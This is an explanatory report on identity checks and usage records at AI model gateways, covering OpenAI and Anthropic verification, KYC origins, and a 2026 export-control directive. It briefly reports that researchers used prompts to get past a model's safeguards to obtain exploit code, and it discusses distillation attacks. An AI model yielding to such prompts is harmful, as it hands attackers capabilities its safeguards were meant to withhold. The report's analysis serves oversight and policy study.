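# Know-your-customer checks for frontier AI model access, and how far a provider's own usage records can be trusted

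## How a model gateway identifies, admits and records its users

A model gateway is the software that every outside request passes through before it reaches an AI model. The company that runs the model and sells access to it (the provider) uses the gateway to check which account sent a request, decide whether that account may make it, and record what the account used. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon all sell access this way through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

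Governments and researchers are interested in gateways because some frontier models (the most capable AI models) could help a user break into computer systems or work on a biological weapon. When a provider keeps such a model on its own machines, outsiders can ordinarily reach it only through a gateway, so the gateway is an obvious place to identify them. Proposals for doing this borrow banking's know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a business verifies who a customer is, assesses the risk the customer poses and watches for changes afterwards. Some proposals would also have a regulator or auditor inspect the resulting records, but the provider writes those records, and its own conduct is part of what the regulator wants to check.

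### The three functions

Model gateways divide their work in a way that predates the models themselves. De Laat (2000), in *Generic AAA Architecture*, proposed a common design for "Authentication, Authorization, Accounting" on computer networks, and engineers still use the abbreviation AAA. O'Reilly's *An Overview of AAA* phrases the three functions as questions a service might ask a caller: who are you, what am I allowed to give you, and what did you do with it?

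Authentication matches a request to an account. Authorisation determines whether that account may make the request. *Introduction to Accounting Management* (Aboba, Arkko and Harrington, 2000) defines accounting as the collection of data on resource consumption for capacity planning, cost allocation, auditing and billing. A forecast of next year's demand can tolerate substantial data loss if the loss introduces no bias. When bills depend on usage, the provider loses money with each missing record, and the billing system must be able to withstand an audit. Records can therefore be good for one purpose and useless for another, which matters a great deal when a regulator wants to reuse billing data.

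### One request, from credential to record

Suppose a software firm has an account with a provider, and a program on the firm's server sends a model a lawyer's request to summarise a contract. The firm is the customer because it holds the account. The lawyer is the end user, the person whose request the model answers.

The program sends the text of the contract with a credential, a secret that shows which account it acts for. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes sending the credential in a request header, under a scheme called Bearer authentication. The credential may be an API key (a secret string that the firm stores and reuses) or a short-lived access token. Anyone who presents the key is treated as the account holder, so OpenAI warns customers not to share a key or leave it in code that runs in a browser or an app. A caller who belongs to several organisations also names the organisation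 and project in the request, and the usage counts towards those.

The gateway first authenticates the request, rejecting it if the key is malformed, revoked or expired. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists this as error 401. The provider can tell from a valid key which account the request belongs to, but not who composed the request or whether a person did. A thief with a valid key therefore passes this check just as the firm does, until someone notices and revokes the key. Revocation at OpenAI takes effect within a few seconds.

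Next the gateway decides whether the account is allowed what it has requested. Anthropic returns error 403 when a key lacks permission for the resource and error 429 when the account has hit a rate limit. Error codes don't always separate this step from the check on the key itself. OpenAI returns 401 both for keys without the necessary permissions and for revoked keys. The gateway decides from what the provider has already stored about the account: its limits, the models open to it and the result of any identity check. The request itself contains no evidence of these, so if the provider stored something false a year ago, the gateway will still apply it today.

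The model then reads the contract and writes the summary. The provider's systems handle both the question and the answer, and can filter either. The content can reveal much about a request's purpose, but a request for help with a software flaw may look much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

The last step is accounting, in which the gateway records the account, the time, the model, the amount used and the outcome. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and Amazon's AWS Bedrock and found that all four meter each request in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The caller receives the token counts along with the answer, and the provider keeps its own record. The firm therefore has some means of checking its bill, but an outsider can check it only if the firm or the provider shares information.

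### Where know-your-customer checks come from

Banks developed KYC under legal pressure, as a defence against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) traces the American version to the Bank Secrecy Act, which the USA PATRIOT Act amended in 2001. By Egan and Heim's account, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 brought a sharp rise in reports. Internationally, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations that member states write into their own law.

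The current US rules for banks are in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number and, if the customer is an individual, the date of birth. It must then verify the customer's identity, using documents such as a passport or other means such as a comparison with public databases, until it can form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". That standard falls well short of certainty. A bank also needs written procedures for cases where it cannot form that belief, covering when to refuse an account, when to close one and when to report the matter.

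Besides identifying and verifying the customer, the bank must understand what the customer wants the account for, so that it can build a risk profile. It must then monitor transactions against that profile, keep customer information up to date and report suspicious activity to the government. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces these duties, warns banks that an identification programme "standing alone, will not be sufficient" to meet them.

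An ordinary API account covers this list very unevenly.

| Step | US bank | Ordinary API account |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Name, address, identification number and, for individuals, date of birth, before the account opens | Contact and payment details |
| Verify | Documents, or comparison with independent sources | Only for certain products, models or programmes |
| Assess risk | A risk profile, and a check against government lists of terrorists | Patchy; OpenAI may screen a business for risk when it verifies it |
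| Monitor | Transactions, and changes in customer information | Requests, through metering and abuse monitoring |
| Report suspicion | A report to the government | No such duty in the AI threshold regimes that Ansari compared |

Providers come closest to banks in monitoring, since they meter every request anyway, and differ most visibly in verification. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported a new scheme under which an organisation would unlock OpenAI's most advanced models with a government-issued ID. OpenAI's current terms, in *API Organization Verification*, still attach the check to particular products, models and programmes. A customer whom OpenAI does not approve can keep using whatever the account could already reach. Verification therefore extends a customer's access, whereas a bank must verify everyone it takes on as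 a customer. Ansari likewise describes what the four companies offer as account identity and request tracing, "not full regulatory KYC".

The banking model may carry over only partly to model gateways. Egan and Heim wrote about compute providers, which rent out the hardware on which others train models, and largely left aside the use of finished models. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) also excluded services that offer access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, although they thought the same measures could help there. Ansari notes that a firm renting a training cluster is a large, identifiable customer with a long contract, while a model gateway receives a great many small requests, many of them from programs.

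*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) is closer to the case of a model gateway, because it concerns access to AI models for people who defend computer systems. In the procedure it sketches, a defender first applies for access. The developer, or a third party acting for it, then looks into the organisation's legal status and security practices, perhaps with background checks on named staff, and grants or refuses access. An approved defender can then log in with a hardware security key or, for the riskiest models, from a secured terminal in a controlled building. Authorisation comes before authentication here, the reverse of the order inside the gateway, because "authorisation" refers to a different decision in each case. KYC informs the decision to admit a customer, which people make once, from documents. The gateway can only apply that decision when its software decides, thousands of times a day,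 whether to admit a request.

### Two uses of the same record

A provider's usage records can serve as evidence about its customers. If someone uses a model to write malicious software and the police trace the code back to the provider, the provider can search its records for the account and pass on the name behind it. Heim and colleagues argue that record keeping links usage to real-world actors in this way and lets investigators attribute an incident after the fact. A provider usually has good reasons to keep these records accurate, because it wants to bill correctly and remove abusers, and a customer who pays for each token may complain about an inflated count.

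A regulator that wants to know whether the provider sold a restricted model only to customers it had verified might ask for the same entries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which regulators would inspect cloud companies' KYC records, usage logs and system configurations. The records are then evidence about the provider that keeps them. An entry showing a sale to an unverified customer, which would help the police in the first case, would here incriminate the provider.

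Heim and colleagues argue that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable because incentives to obscure results are growing. They propose using the compute provider as a separate source of information between the AI company and the regulator. A gateway that the AI company runs for itself offers no such separation. Compute providers are not always independent either, since, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the firms that do.

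Network engineers faced a milder form of this problem long ago. Aboba and colleagues distinguish accounting within one organisation, where the parties trust each other, from accounting across organisations, where they "cannot be assumed to trust each other". If an intermediary receives raw accounting messages and passes on only summaries, a recipient who doesn't trust it has trouble verifying the summaries without the original messages. Their remedy is to forward the originals, with protection that reveals any changes made on the way. This works for a recipient who distrusts the intermediary, but it does much less for a regulator who distrusts the provider, because the provider also produces the originals. Aboba and colleagues also hold that a credible audit needs data collection at least as reliable as the audited organisation's accounting process, but a regulator who sees only what the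 provider sends collects no data of its own.

In his survey, Ansari distinguishes monitoring, which tells a regulator what happened, from verification, which gives the regulator reason to believe the report. He examined twenty mechanisms for overseeing models in use and judged that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but that they are ready only when the operator cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. He rated the mechanism for account identity and request tracing against twelve combinations of adversary and skill, and found it adequate in two, partly adequate in two, inadequate in two and not applicable in the other six. These are largely one researcher's ratings (a second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness), so the exact counts deserve less weight than the pattern.

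There is some direct evidence that sellers of model access misstate what they sell. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites tests of "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer an official model. The tests compared each service's behaviour with that of the model it advertised, and 45.83% of these fingerprint checks failed. The finding applies to third-party sellers, not to OpenAI or Anthropic, but it shows that the model name in a usage record can be wrong on a large scale when buyers take the seller's word for it.

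### The argument in five premises

Anyone who relies on gateways for oversight claims that KYC checks keep the wrong people away from a model and that an outside party can confirm this from the provider's records. Together, these claims depend on five premises.

1. **The provider knows who the account holder is.** If this is false, a ban falls on a name. The person behind it can return under another name, and an investigator who follows the record arrives at a shell company or a borrowed passport.

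2. **What the provider knows is enough to decide on access.** A provider may have a customer's identity exactly right and still admit someone who means harm, because a passport carries no information about intentions and a first offender appears on no list. The error can also run the other way and shut out a legitimate researcher.

3. **The account holder is the real user.** If this fails, every check may be accurate and concern the wrong person. The vetted firm's key may be in the hands of a thief, or of a reseller (a business that buys access and sells it on) whose own clients the provider has never heard of.

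4. **Every use leaves a record that reaches someone able to act.** An entirely honest provider can fall short here. Some use may bypass the gateway, or the provider may delete a record before anyone asks for it. A record may also sit on the provider's servers, accurate and unread, while the misuse continues.

5. **The record is accurate, unaltered and complete.** If the provider can write a false entry, change a true one or leave one out without detection, an outside recipient cannot tell a compliant provider from one that merely reports compliance.

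A false record can hide every other failure on the list, so unless the outsider can rule out false records, they have no grounds for saying the controls work, even if they do. Even a true record can miss a theft. When a thief uses the software firm's key, the gateway correctly records the firm's account, the time, the model and the number of tokens, but these entries don't show that someone outside the firm used the key.

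## Establishing who an account holder is

The software firm in the earlier example could have opened its account with just a shared mailbox and a director's credit card, or it could also have submitted its registration papers and the director's passport. The gateway accepts the same kind of key and writes the same kind of usage record either way. But an investigator who follows the record learns far more if the provider has seen the passport.

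How well a provider knows its account holders depends on identity proofing, which means using documents or other evidence to link an account to a real person or registered organisation.

### Grades of knowledge about a customer

A provider can ask for roughly five kinds of evidence, each requiring more effort or disclosure from the customer than an email address does.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What can defeat it |
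|---|---|---|
| Working email address and payment card | Someone can read the mailbox, and a bank accepted the charge | A throwaway mailbox; a stolen or borrowed card |
| Government document and live selfie | The person at the camera matches the portrait on a document that looks genuine | A forged document; a synthetic face; a real person who verifies for somebody else |
| Company registration | A company with this name and number exists | A shell company; an impostor who uses a real company's details |
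| Beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company) | Who stands behind the company | Nominees who hold shares for somebody else |
| Stated purpose | What the customer claimed on a particular date | A lie, or a later change of plan |

A provider that wants to know a business customer well needs the company's registration number, a passport from the person claiming to represent it, and some evidence that connects the two. The registration number doesn't identify anyone in the company, and the person with the passport may have no authority to act for it.

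In a document-and-selfie check, software reads the document, looks for signs of alteration and compares the portrait with a new picture of the applicant. It may also test for liveness, which means checking that a living person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph, mask or recording. Attackers can try to present a fake to the camera, or feed generated video into the software as if it came from the camera. Better image analysis helps against both, but not against an accomplice with a genuine passport who agrees to sit for the selfie, because the provider then correctly identifies the accomplice rather than the person they are helping.

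For companies, Didit, which sells identity checks, says in its blog post *Business Verification for AI API Access* that the checks should establish whether the company is real and who runs it. The post cites Anthropic's February 2026 promise of "strengthened verification for educational and startup accounts", one of its measures against distillation attacks, in which outsiders collect a model's answers to train a rival. Didit argues that programmes for such accounts are vulnerable because they offer generous quotas and credits but have traditionally asked for little proof. Didit has an interest in selling more checks, but its argument is plausible, since a new company has few records to compare with its claims.

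A stated purpose is the weakest evidence when the customer first gives it. It becomes more useful later, when the provider can compare it with what the account does. If a software firm said it summarises contracts but its account starts probing networks for flaws, the mismatch gives the provider a reason to ask questions.

### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI introduced its check for API organisations in April 2025. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* reported at the time that each government-issued ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the check because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies through the API. ax Inc.'s guide to the process, *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, told customers to add a payment method first and then have the ID holder complete the face photograph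 in person.

By October 2026 OpenAI had split the process into business verification and identity verification. Some products may require both, while others, such as advertising, require only the business check. For business verification, OpenAI asks for the organisation's legal name, address, contact information, and activities or intended use. It may also request a tax or registration number and evidence that the person submitting the papers is authorised to do so. It may check these details against official registers and screen the business for risk. The published requirements don't include identifying beneficial owners, so a shell company with correct papers could meet them, although a reviewer might still ask for more.

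To verify identity, OpenAI requires an unexpired, original, physical ID that shows a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait. It accepts passports, driving licences, state, provincial and national ID cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards. It refuses student cards, bank cards and company badges, as well as photocopies, screenshots, scans and digital IDs. It may also ask for a selfie.

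OpenAI has tightened its limit on reuse. An individual can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI warns that attempts at more may lead to blocked access. The rule makes it harder to run many accounts, since somebody who wants ten verified organisations needs ten identities. It also inconveniences honest people. A contributor to *Unable to reset the verification link*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, called even the 90-day version a "preposterous scheme" that ignored consultants who build products for several clients. The same contributor suggested finding another willing person to invite. If that person then verifies, OpenAI has a true identity on file for someone who may have no part in running the organisation, and it could not tell from that record whether an honest consultant or a fraudster had made the arrangement.

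Even without such a workaround, the check covers only one person per organisation. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that OpenAI's scheme focused on "individual organization verification—not individual user verification". In the software firm's case, OpenAI would know who the director was, and perhaps the company, but not the lawyer whose contract the model processes.

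### Anthropic's checks through Persona

Anthropic began asking some users of its chatbot Claude for identification in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) called Claude the first major AI chatbot with such a check. The verification company Persona Identities carries out the check.

Anthropic has given several accounts of when it asks users to verify their identity. Its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, says a prompt may appear when users access certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. In April a spokesperson gave a narrower account, which Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) repeated from Business Insider, saying that the checks applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse. In June the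 spokesperson Michael Aciman said the new policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Forrester's analysis of the launch, *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, noted that Anthropic had not specified the use cases. The statements are compatible if the help page describes what Anthropic may do and the spokespeople described what it mostly does. Either way, most people with a Claude account have not shown an identity document.

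Anthropic accepts documents similar to those OpenAI accepts: an original passport, driving licence, or state, provincial or national identity card. It does not accept copies, digital IDs or student cards, and it may also require a live selfie. It uses another company, Yoti, for a separate check of whether a user is over 18, which it explains in *Age assurance on Claude*.

Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but says it does not copy or store them. As the data controller, Anthropic decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps it. In June 2026 Anthropic told users on its help page that Persona had to delete the data in line with Anthropic's retention limits and applicable law. By August Anthropic referred more generally to "fraud prevention partners" and had dropped the sentence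 on deletion, though it still said that it sets the retention period. Neither version of the help page specifies a number of days. OpenAI's verification article gives neither a retention period nor the name of the company that holds the images. A contributor to another forum thread, *Organization could not be verified*, wrote that Persona's service handles OpenAI's entire process, and warned users not to send their ID to OpenAI's support staff.

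The important question for oversight of gateways is whether Anthropic also checks its API customers. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes of 8 July 2026, including the new section on verification data, to its consumer plans (Claude Free, Pro and Max). The changes do not apply to the Team and Enterprise plans or to the Claude Developer Platform, where customers buy API access. Press reports are therefore right to describe the policy as one for consumers.

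A privacy policy governs how a company treats data, however, and doesn't settle whom the company may check under other contracts. By August Anthropic had added business verification to its help page. An organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it must supply ID and possibly a selfie. Anthropic doesn't state which products this covers, and neither document commits it to verifying an API customer before issuing a key. Anthropic's *Add or update your Claude Console organization's tax or VAT ID* treats even the tax number as optional when a customer creates an API organisation. A chatbot subscriber might therefore have to show a passport while a company sending thousands of requests a day has given only an address and a means of payment.

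### The difference between a login and a KYC check

Ordinary sign-up at other providers can reveal little about the account holder. ClickUp's *Hur du använder Gemini API i dina AI-arbetsflöden*, a Swedish guide for developers, explains how to get an API key for Google's Gemini models. The customer signs in to Google AI Studio with a Google account, creates a key and copies it. The steps don't include showing an identity document. The login establishes only that the same account is being used again, though Google may know more about a large business customer from its contract or invoices.

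Litan pointed out that Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, instead connects its login system to the identity systems that businesses already run for their staff. An employer usually knows more about its employees than a model provider could learn from photographs of their passports. But Microsoft then has to trust the employer to name the right people and to remove those who leave.

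Stronger login technology doesn't establish who an account holder is. Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, sells a bundle customised for OpenAI, and Jadhav (2026) reported its extension to markets including Japan, Mexico and Egypt in *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries*. A physical key makes an account much harder to steal, but it doesn't verify the name given by the person who registered it.

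Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe, in IT Brew, likened OpenAI's identity verification scheme to the know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cryptocurrency, and Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* placed it in a wider trend that includes KYC and age checks. The comparison with KYC fits the step in which a bank verifies a customer's name, but not the bank's other duties, such as risk profiling and monitoring, which require more than the name a passport scan supplies.

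The scan also goes out of date. After the software firm passes its check, the director may resign, a new owner may buy the company, or a government may place the firm on a sanctions list, and the key will still work. OpenAI requires the ID to be unexpired when the customer submits it, but its verification article sets no date for a fresh check. Anthropic asks when an account looks suspicious, which updates the information at a useful moment, but a patient customer who behaves normally would avoid the prompt. Repeating the check whenever an account changes its owner, administrator or payment card would catch some of these cases and cost less than checking everyone each year, although a provider can't notice a change of owner if it doesn't record owners.

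### How often the checks go wrong

An identity check can accept a false identity or reject a true one, and a stricter setting usually accepts fewer false identities but rejects more true ones. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reasons for failure on their help pages, such as blurry photographs and expired documents, but they publish no rate for either error. Anthropic says users resolve most failures by retaking the photograph or using another ID.

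A provider can use its own records to count the applicants it rejected, but not the false identities it accepted, because a successful forgery is recorded as an ordinary success. To estimate that number, someone has to send known fakes through the system and see how many pass. The estimate holds only for the kinds of fakes tested, which is a serious limitation when image generators improve from month to month. IT Brew cited an FBI warning that more fraudsters were using AI-generated text, images, video and audio. The warning is a reason to take synthetic faces seriously, but it doesn't indicate how often one would pass Persona's check.

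An identity check can look accurate and still reject more genuine applicants than impostors. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply, 100 of them with false identities, and that the check stops 95% of the false identities and wrongly rejects 2% of the 9,900 genuine applicants. The provider would turn away 95 impostors and 198 genuine applicants, so about two-thirds of the people it rejected would be genuine. Five impostors would still get through.

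Repeated attempts make it more likely that a fake will be accepted. If a fake passes with probability *p* and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, an attacker who tries ten different fakes has a 40% chance of getting one accepted. A provider can limit attempts, but honest applicants with bad cameras sometimes need to retry. Anthropic allows several attempts within one session. OpenAI offers retries or appeals only in some of its procedures and says its staff cannot override a result.

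This strictness has caused problems for customers. ryanlldridge, a user of OpenAI's forum, submitted a screenshot instead of a photograph of the physical card and then found that the organisation could not try again. In *Organization could not be verified*, a customer reported failing with a passport, a driving licence and a national ID in turn, apparently because the verification link kept expiring. OpenAI_Support (2025), in *"Verify Organization" Issue*, responded to one group of complaints in November 2025 with "We're looking into this!" One related thread had drawn 43 replies and more than 8,500 views by the following April. These figures show that the problem affected more than one customer, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because customers who pass have no reason to post and OpenAI has not said how many applied.

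A provider can also read a document correctly but draw the wrong conclusion. In October 2026, users complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts as soon as they uploaded Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described a Russian citizen who lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand but not in Russia, and its published policy restricts access by location rather than nationality. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar suspensions.

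Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality alone had caused the bans. If Anthropic mainly asks for ID from accounts it has already flagged, as its spokespeople said, it suspected these users before they uploaded anything, which could also explain the bans. One user published an unauthenticated message, attributed to Anthropic, that cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations. Meduza also reported that some holders of Chinese passports passed, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China either, which counts against a simple ban on citizens of every unsupported country. The speed of the suspensions still suggests that the passports played some part. If Anthropic did treat them as evidence of location, it made a basic mistake, because a passport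 shows citizenship but not where the holder lives. A residence permit, which OpenAI lists among its accepted documents, would be better evidence.

### Privacy objections and the companies' replies

Many users objected to handing over an ID at all. The Free Press Journal reported that some called Anthropic's requirement a "dealbreaker" and said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Others distrusted Persona, the company that would hold the pictures. SC Media noted earlier criticism of Persona's retention policies and its ties to Peter Thiel, an investor in both Persona and Anthropic.

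Anthropic replied that it collects only the data it needs, does not train models on it and never shares it for marketing. It also pointed to the contract that limits what Persona may do. Users cannot observe whether the companies keep these promises, which address misuse of the data more than the risk of a breach. Anthropic keeps the images off its own systems, so a thief who breaks into them would not find a store of passports. But this concentrates the images at Persona, which also verifies people for other companies.

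The facial data raise a separate legal problem. Anthropic's policy covers a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software can use to compare faces. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, such templates may count as biometric information under state privacy laws, and the Miami Herald named Illinois as a state that protects them. Theft of a template is also harder to remedy than theft of a passport, because the person can't replace their face.

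Consent is also in dispute. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes Anthropic's policy as saying that it collects the data "if you choose to do so". In PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, technology lawyer Tanya Chib objected that the policy doesn't say what happens to a user who declines, which she raised as a concern under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. She added that most users would not notice that a company they had never heard of was processing their biometric data. OpenAI is clearer about its product checks, since a customer who isn't approved keeps the access they already had. But when it questions whether someone may use its services at all, OpenAI says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it makes no exceptions.

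Deleting the data quickly would meet several of these objections but also weaken the check. To enforce a limit of one account per person, a provider or its contractor must keep some record of everyone it has verified. A scrambled form of the document number is enough to recognise the same passport again, so the picture of the passport need not be kept. But a banned customer could get past that by returning with a driving licence, and the obvious way to recognise them is to keep the template of their face.

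## Turning identity into permission

The software firm's registration papers and its director's passport, if genuine, establish who the firm is. To decide whether the firm may use a model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's computers, the provider also has to judge what the firm is likely to do.

The provider writes the access rule in advance. For each request, the gateway checks facts about the caller, the model and the task against the rule, then allows, limits or refuses the request. Engineers call these facts attributes, and the method attribute-based access control.

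### One rule and two callers

The caller's account shows whether and when the provider verified the business, and what it has approved the business to do. The request names the model. The task is harder to establish because a caller can describe it falsely, so the provider has to estimate it from the content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests and answers.

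A rule for security work on a restricted model might read as follows, with the gateway applying the first line that fits:

1. If the task has almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, refuse it.
2. If the task could serve defence or attack, such as finding a flaw in software, allow it only if the provider approved the organisation for security work within the past year and the organisation has assigned that approval to the group sending the request. Otherwise, send the request to a weaker model.
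3. Allow any other task.

Two customers each ask the model to find the flaw in a login page and write a short program that exploits it. The first tests hospital networks for weaknesses, and the provider approved it for this work in March. The request matches line 2 and comes from the right group, and the approval is recent, so the gateway allows it. The second customer is the software firm. The provider has verified its identity just as thoroughly but has never approved it for security work, so a weaker model answers. Line 3 still allows the firm's lawyer to get a contract summarised, and line 1 prevents the hospital tester from getting ransomware written.

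Under the same rule, the gateway treats a customer as unapproved if it has no record of an approval. This is cautious, and it causes little trouble when most customers never ask for security work.

A provider can limit a request without refusing it outright. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The larger margin catches more attackers but also frustrates more programmers. If a provider knows that a caller works in network defense, it can reduce the margin for that caller alone. Verified attributes are most useful for requests like these, which could be either harmless or malicious.

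### The June 2026 export-control directive

A gateway can apply a rule only if it has data on the attributes the rule depends on. In June 2026 the US government imposed a rule on Anthropic that depended on an attribute the company had no data on.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

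On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reproduces a Bloomberg report, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's requirement that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person on American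 soil that the law treats as exports to that person's country.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

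Lawyers doubted that these powers covered a chatbot or an API. BIS had published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it is a stretch to call the answer a "release" of the technology. Commerce might reply that distillation can extract much of a model's ability from its answers. The essay finds this weak, because the regulations exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued over the directive on 23 June but dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as its law firm relates in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer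 Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone on the evening of 12 June. It also asked Amazon's cloud business, which resold them, to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. In its statement that day, Anthropic said only that it had to do this "to ensure compliance". On 30 June it explained that the order had left it no time to prepare and that it could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

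Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but a nationality check would have required so much that the technical explanation is convincing on its own.

### What a nationality check would have required

The software firm's server sends every request with the same key, whether it came from the lawyer, a programmer or a scheduled task, so the gateway doesn't have the lawyer's name or nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the problem went well beyond direct logins. A foreign employee might reach the model through an internal tool, a sales platform or an autonomous agent without knowing which model was answering.

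To obey the letter and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed verified information about every person behind every business account. The software firm would have had to check each employee's passport or immigration papers. Its server would then have had to log in each employee separately and attach to each request a signed statement that the user was not a foreign person. Anthropic's gateway would have had to check the signature and refuse any request without one.

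The statement could have been just a yes or no, so that Anthropic never saw the passports. But Anthropic would then have relied on thousands of employers to check their staff properly and keep the information up to date. It would also have needed a policy for agents that run unattended overnight. Anthropic could consider the nationality of the person who started the agent or of everyone who reads the results, and these might differ.

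Checking the company instead of its staff would not have solved the problem. Suppose that one employee in twenty is a foreign person and that firms hire without regard to this. A firm with 40 employees has about an 87% chance of employing at least one. If Anthropic had blocked every firm that employed a foreign person, it would have blocked most businesses of that size, along with all their American staff.

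Individual subscribers would have been easier to check. Dean Ball, a former White House official, expected such checks and told users to be ready to prove their citizenship, The Express Tribune reported. But Anthropic had asked few subscribers for any document, and the driving licence it accepts as proof of identity does not ordinarily show citizenship. Some users who had already passed its identity check would have had to submit a passport too.

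Anthropic had no nationality on file for most callers, so it had to decide whether to allow or refuse them. Allowing them risked criminal penalties, but refusing them meant turning away nearly everyone, which differed little from switching the models off.

### Four attributes that sound alike

Anthropic had other geographical information about its customers, but none of it could replace what the letter required. The letter's term "foreign person" also differs slightly from "foreign national". As Harvard Law Review points out, the definition of "foreign person" excludes lawful residents as well as citizens, and it includes organisations incorporated abroad.

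| Attribute | Usual evidence | How it could give the wrong answer under the June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Country of connection | Internet address of each request | A server in Virginia passes on requests from staff in Toronto |
| Billing country | Payment card or invoice | A US parent company pays for its office in Germany |
| Country of residence | Residence permit or proof of address | An Indian engineer lives in Boston on a temporary work visa |
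| Nationality | Passport | A French citizen has permanent residence in the United States |

The first two checks, on internet address and billing details, are easy because the provider already receives both. They are also the furthest from what the letter required. The Indian engineer connects from Boston and her American employer pays the bill, so the provider can't distinguish her from an American colleague without checking her papers. A gateway that tested only passports would turn away the French resident, even though he falls outside the definition.

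Location mattered too, because Lutnick's requirement covered exports "to any destination worldwide". If remote access is an export, the literal wording would have stopped an American from using Fable 5 on a trip to Paris. Anthropic, however, described the order as covering only foreign nationals. A gateway that followed the wording closely would have had to check both where a request came from and the sender's immigration status.

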